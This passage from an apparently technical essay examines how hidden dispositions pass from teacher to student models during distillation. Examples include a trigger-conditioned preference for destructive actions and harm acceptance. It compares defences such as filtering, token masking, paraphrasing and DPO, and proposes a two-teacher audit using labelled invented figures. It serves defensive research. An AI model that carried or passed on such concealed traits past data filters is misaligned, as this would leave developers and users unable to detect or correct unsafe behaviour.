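The result in CTGT's announcement, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, calls for caution mainly because evasiveness about one topic is a conditional trait, and such traits may transfer less readily. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to prefer destruction only after a trigger phrase, and its students did not inherit the preference, although the teacher had learned it only weakly. CTGT also tested only one pair of models and, as Semafor reports, did not test prompts that would trigger general safety rules. A reader of the announcement objected that the result was self-evident because the training data had no sensitive content about China. That goes too far, because a trait can transfer through unrelated data, as it did in Tang and Yen's science answers, which contained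 nothing about trading injuries for profit.

### Defences compared

Filtering has worked least well against these traits. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, a judging model checked the plans that had passed the word filter and removed one of 1,200. The student's average rate of destructive first actions did not fall (41.8% with the judge, 35.5% without). Dixit's result with harmful steps removed is consistent with this. Dixit also cites a 2026 finding by Draganov and colleagues, known as phantom transfer, that traits can pass between model families despite content filtering.

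Filtering may itself leave information about the trait in the data. Across three runs, Dang and colleagues' filter discarded 84%, 39% and 68% of the deletion-trained teacher's plans, but at most 3 of 400 from either control teacher. In one run it left plans for only 22 of the 60 prompts. Which prompts survived therefore depended on the teacher's habit, even though each surviving plan looked harmless. This can't be the only way the trait transfers, because transfer also occurred in larger models for which the filter kept most of the data. If a filter rejects most of one teacher's answers, the company has reason to suspect the rest.

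Tang and Yen tested several other defences on the same two students. The table shows the difference in harm avoidance between students of two teachers, in percentage points, without and with each defence. Most rows compare the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers. The preference-training rows compare the harm-accepting teacher with the original, so their gaps without a defence are smaller.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
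|---|---|---|
| Leave out divergence tokens | 27.7 → 19.6 | 23.5 → 9.5 |
| Leave out as many random tokens | 27.7 → 27.1 | 23.5 → 26.1 |
| Ministral-8B rewrites the answers | 27.7 → 17.3 | 23.5 → 14.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B rewrites the answers | 27.7 → 26.5 | 23.5 → 7.3 |
| Student writes, teacher scores (mean of three seeds) | 23.2 → 7.4 | 19.6 → 9.0 |
| General preference training afterwards | 14.6 → 12.8 | 16.6 → 7.0 |
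| Targeted preference training afterwards | 14.6 → 15.0 | 16.6 → 7.6 |

**Masking.** Tang and Yen left the divergence tokens out of the loss. These were about 2% of positions and mostly ordinary words, such as "how" and "rather". Masking them cut Granite's gap by more than half, while masking random tokens did not reduce it. The evidence for Qwen2.5-7B is weaker, because its masked gap (19.6) was larger than the gap in one of the unmasked repeats (18.7). Qwen's gap narrowed because the harm-avoiding teacher's student became less cautious, while the harm-accepting teacher's student stayed almost unchanged (31.7% with masking, 31.0% without).

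The company would struggle to use this defence anyway. Tang and Yen found the divergence tokens by running both teachers over every answer. The company has no version of its frontier teacher with the opposite disposition, and if the teacher is closed, the company also can't see its next-token predictions.

One defence was to have an untrained copy of one of the student models paraphrase every answer before training. The gap between the two trained teachers' students stayed statistically significant in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. For the Granite student, the gap was smallest when Granite did the rewriting, which fits the earlier suggestion that a student should paraphrase its teacher's answers. But the rewriter can also influence the student. After training on rewritten answers from the original teacher, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 14.5 points less often than before training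 when Ministral was the rewriter, and 18.6 points more often when Granite was. That 33-point difference is larger than any gap between the two trained teachers' students.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text the student generates, and the student is never trained on text the teacher wrote. Even so, the harm-accepting teacher's students avoided harm less often. The gaps are much smaller than with imitation, but the learning rate was also ten times lower, so the table can't show how much the method itself protects the student. Granite's accuracy on unseen science questions fell below its starting level in all nine runs, which makes this a poor test of the method for that student.

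**Preference training.** Tang and Yen trained the finished students with DPO on 5,000 pairs of safer and less safe responses. Harm avoidance in the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student rose from 28.1% to 65.5%, well above the 44.7% of the original teacher's student without DPO. This may be enough for a company that only wants a cautious model, but the two students still differed by 7 points when both had received DPO. DPO also made the harm-accepting teacher's student less willing to accept a loss when only property was at risk, from 92.7% of the time to 75.4%. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 safety responses to the same prompts cut that student's harm avoidance to 4.1% and raised its compliance with HarmBench requests from 7% to 61%.

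Mixing teachers did about as well as any of these defences and is simpler. Replacing half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's raised harm avoidance from 31.0% to 47.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28.1% to 38.2% for Granite, with no significant loss of accuracy. This works only if the second teacher lacks the trait, so the company has to test that teacher for it. Inoculation prompting would also require the company to know which trait to name.

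Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave on ambiguous tasks instead of relying on inspection of the data. They did not measure how often such an audit would catch an inherited trait. An audit does not remove the trait, but the company can use it to identify which teacher to avoid.

### A test with two teachers

Suppose the company is choosing between teachers A and B for its Python functions. It sends both teachers the same specifications and keeps only the specifications for which both produced an accepted function. It stores one function from each teacher per specification, so the two datasets have the same prompts and size. It then trains four copies of the student on each dataset, changing only the random seed. It trains four more copies on accepted functions that the student itself wrote for the same specifications, to measure the effect of fine-tuning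 without an outside teacher.

All twelve students then take tests unrelated to writing functions. One could be Dang and colleagues' kind of task, with a suspicious file that the model can delete or archive. The teachers and the original student take the same tests. The results might look like this, with invented percentages for how often each model chooses deletion first:

| Source of the training functions | Source model's own rate | Rates of the four students | Average |
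|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 30% | 14%, 16%, 20%, 22% | 18% |
| Teacher B | 10% | 7%, 9%, 11%, 13% | 10% |
| The original student | 6% | 7%, 8%, 10%, 11% | 9% |

Fine-tuning alone raised the rate from 6% to 9%. The rate for teacher A's students is 8 points higher than for teacher B's. The teachers themselves differ by 20 points in the same direction, so the students have taken on about 40% of that difference. With only one student per teacher, the company might have compared 14% with 13% and seen no effect, or compared 22% with 7% and overestimated it.

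Every student of teacher A is above every student of teacher B. If the teacher made no difference, a complete separation in either direction would occur by chance with probability

$$2 \Big/ \binom{8}{4} = \frac{2}{70} \approx 2.9\%.$$

With three students per teacher, the probability of complete separation by luck would be $2/20 = 10\%$, so four is a sensible minimum. Testing many behaviours raises the risk of a false alarm. Even with four students per teacher, the chance that at least one of ten independent tests shows complete separation by luck is about 25%. The company should therefore train new students to confirm any difference before it rejects a teacher.

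If the students differ on a test where the teachers score the same, the cause may still be something visible. The company should look first at the form of the answers, since terse plans were enough to make Dang and colleagues' control students act too soon. It should also run each test with and without the system prompt from training, because some inherited traits appear only with that prompt. A trait that both teachers share won't show up when the company compares A with B, so detecting it requires the students trained on their own functions.
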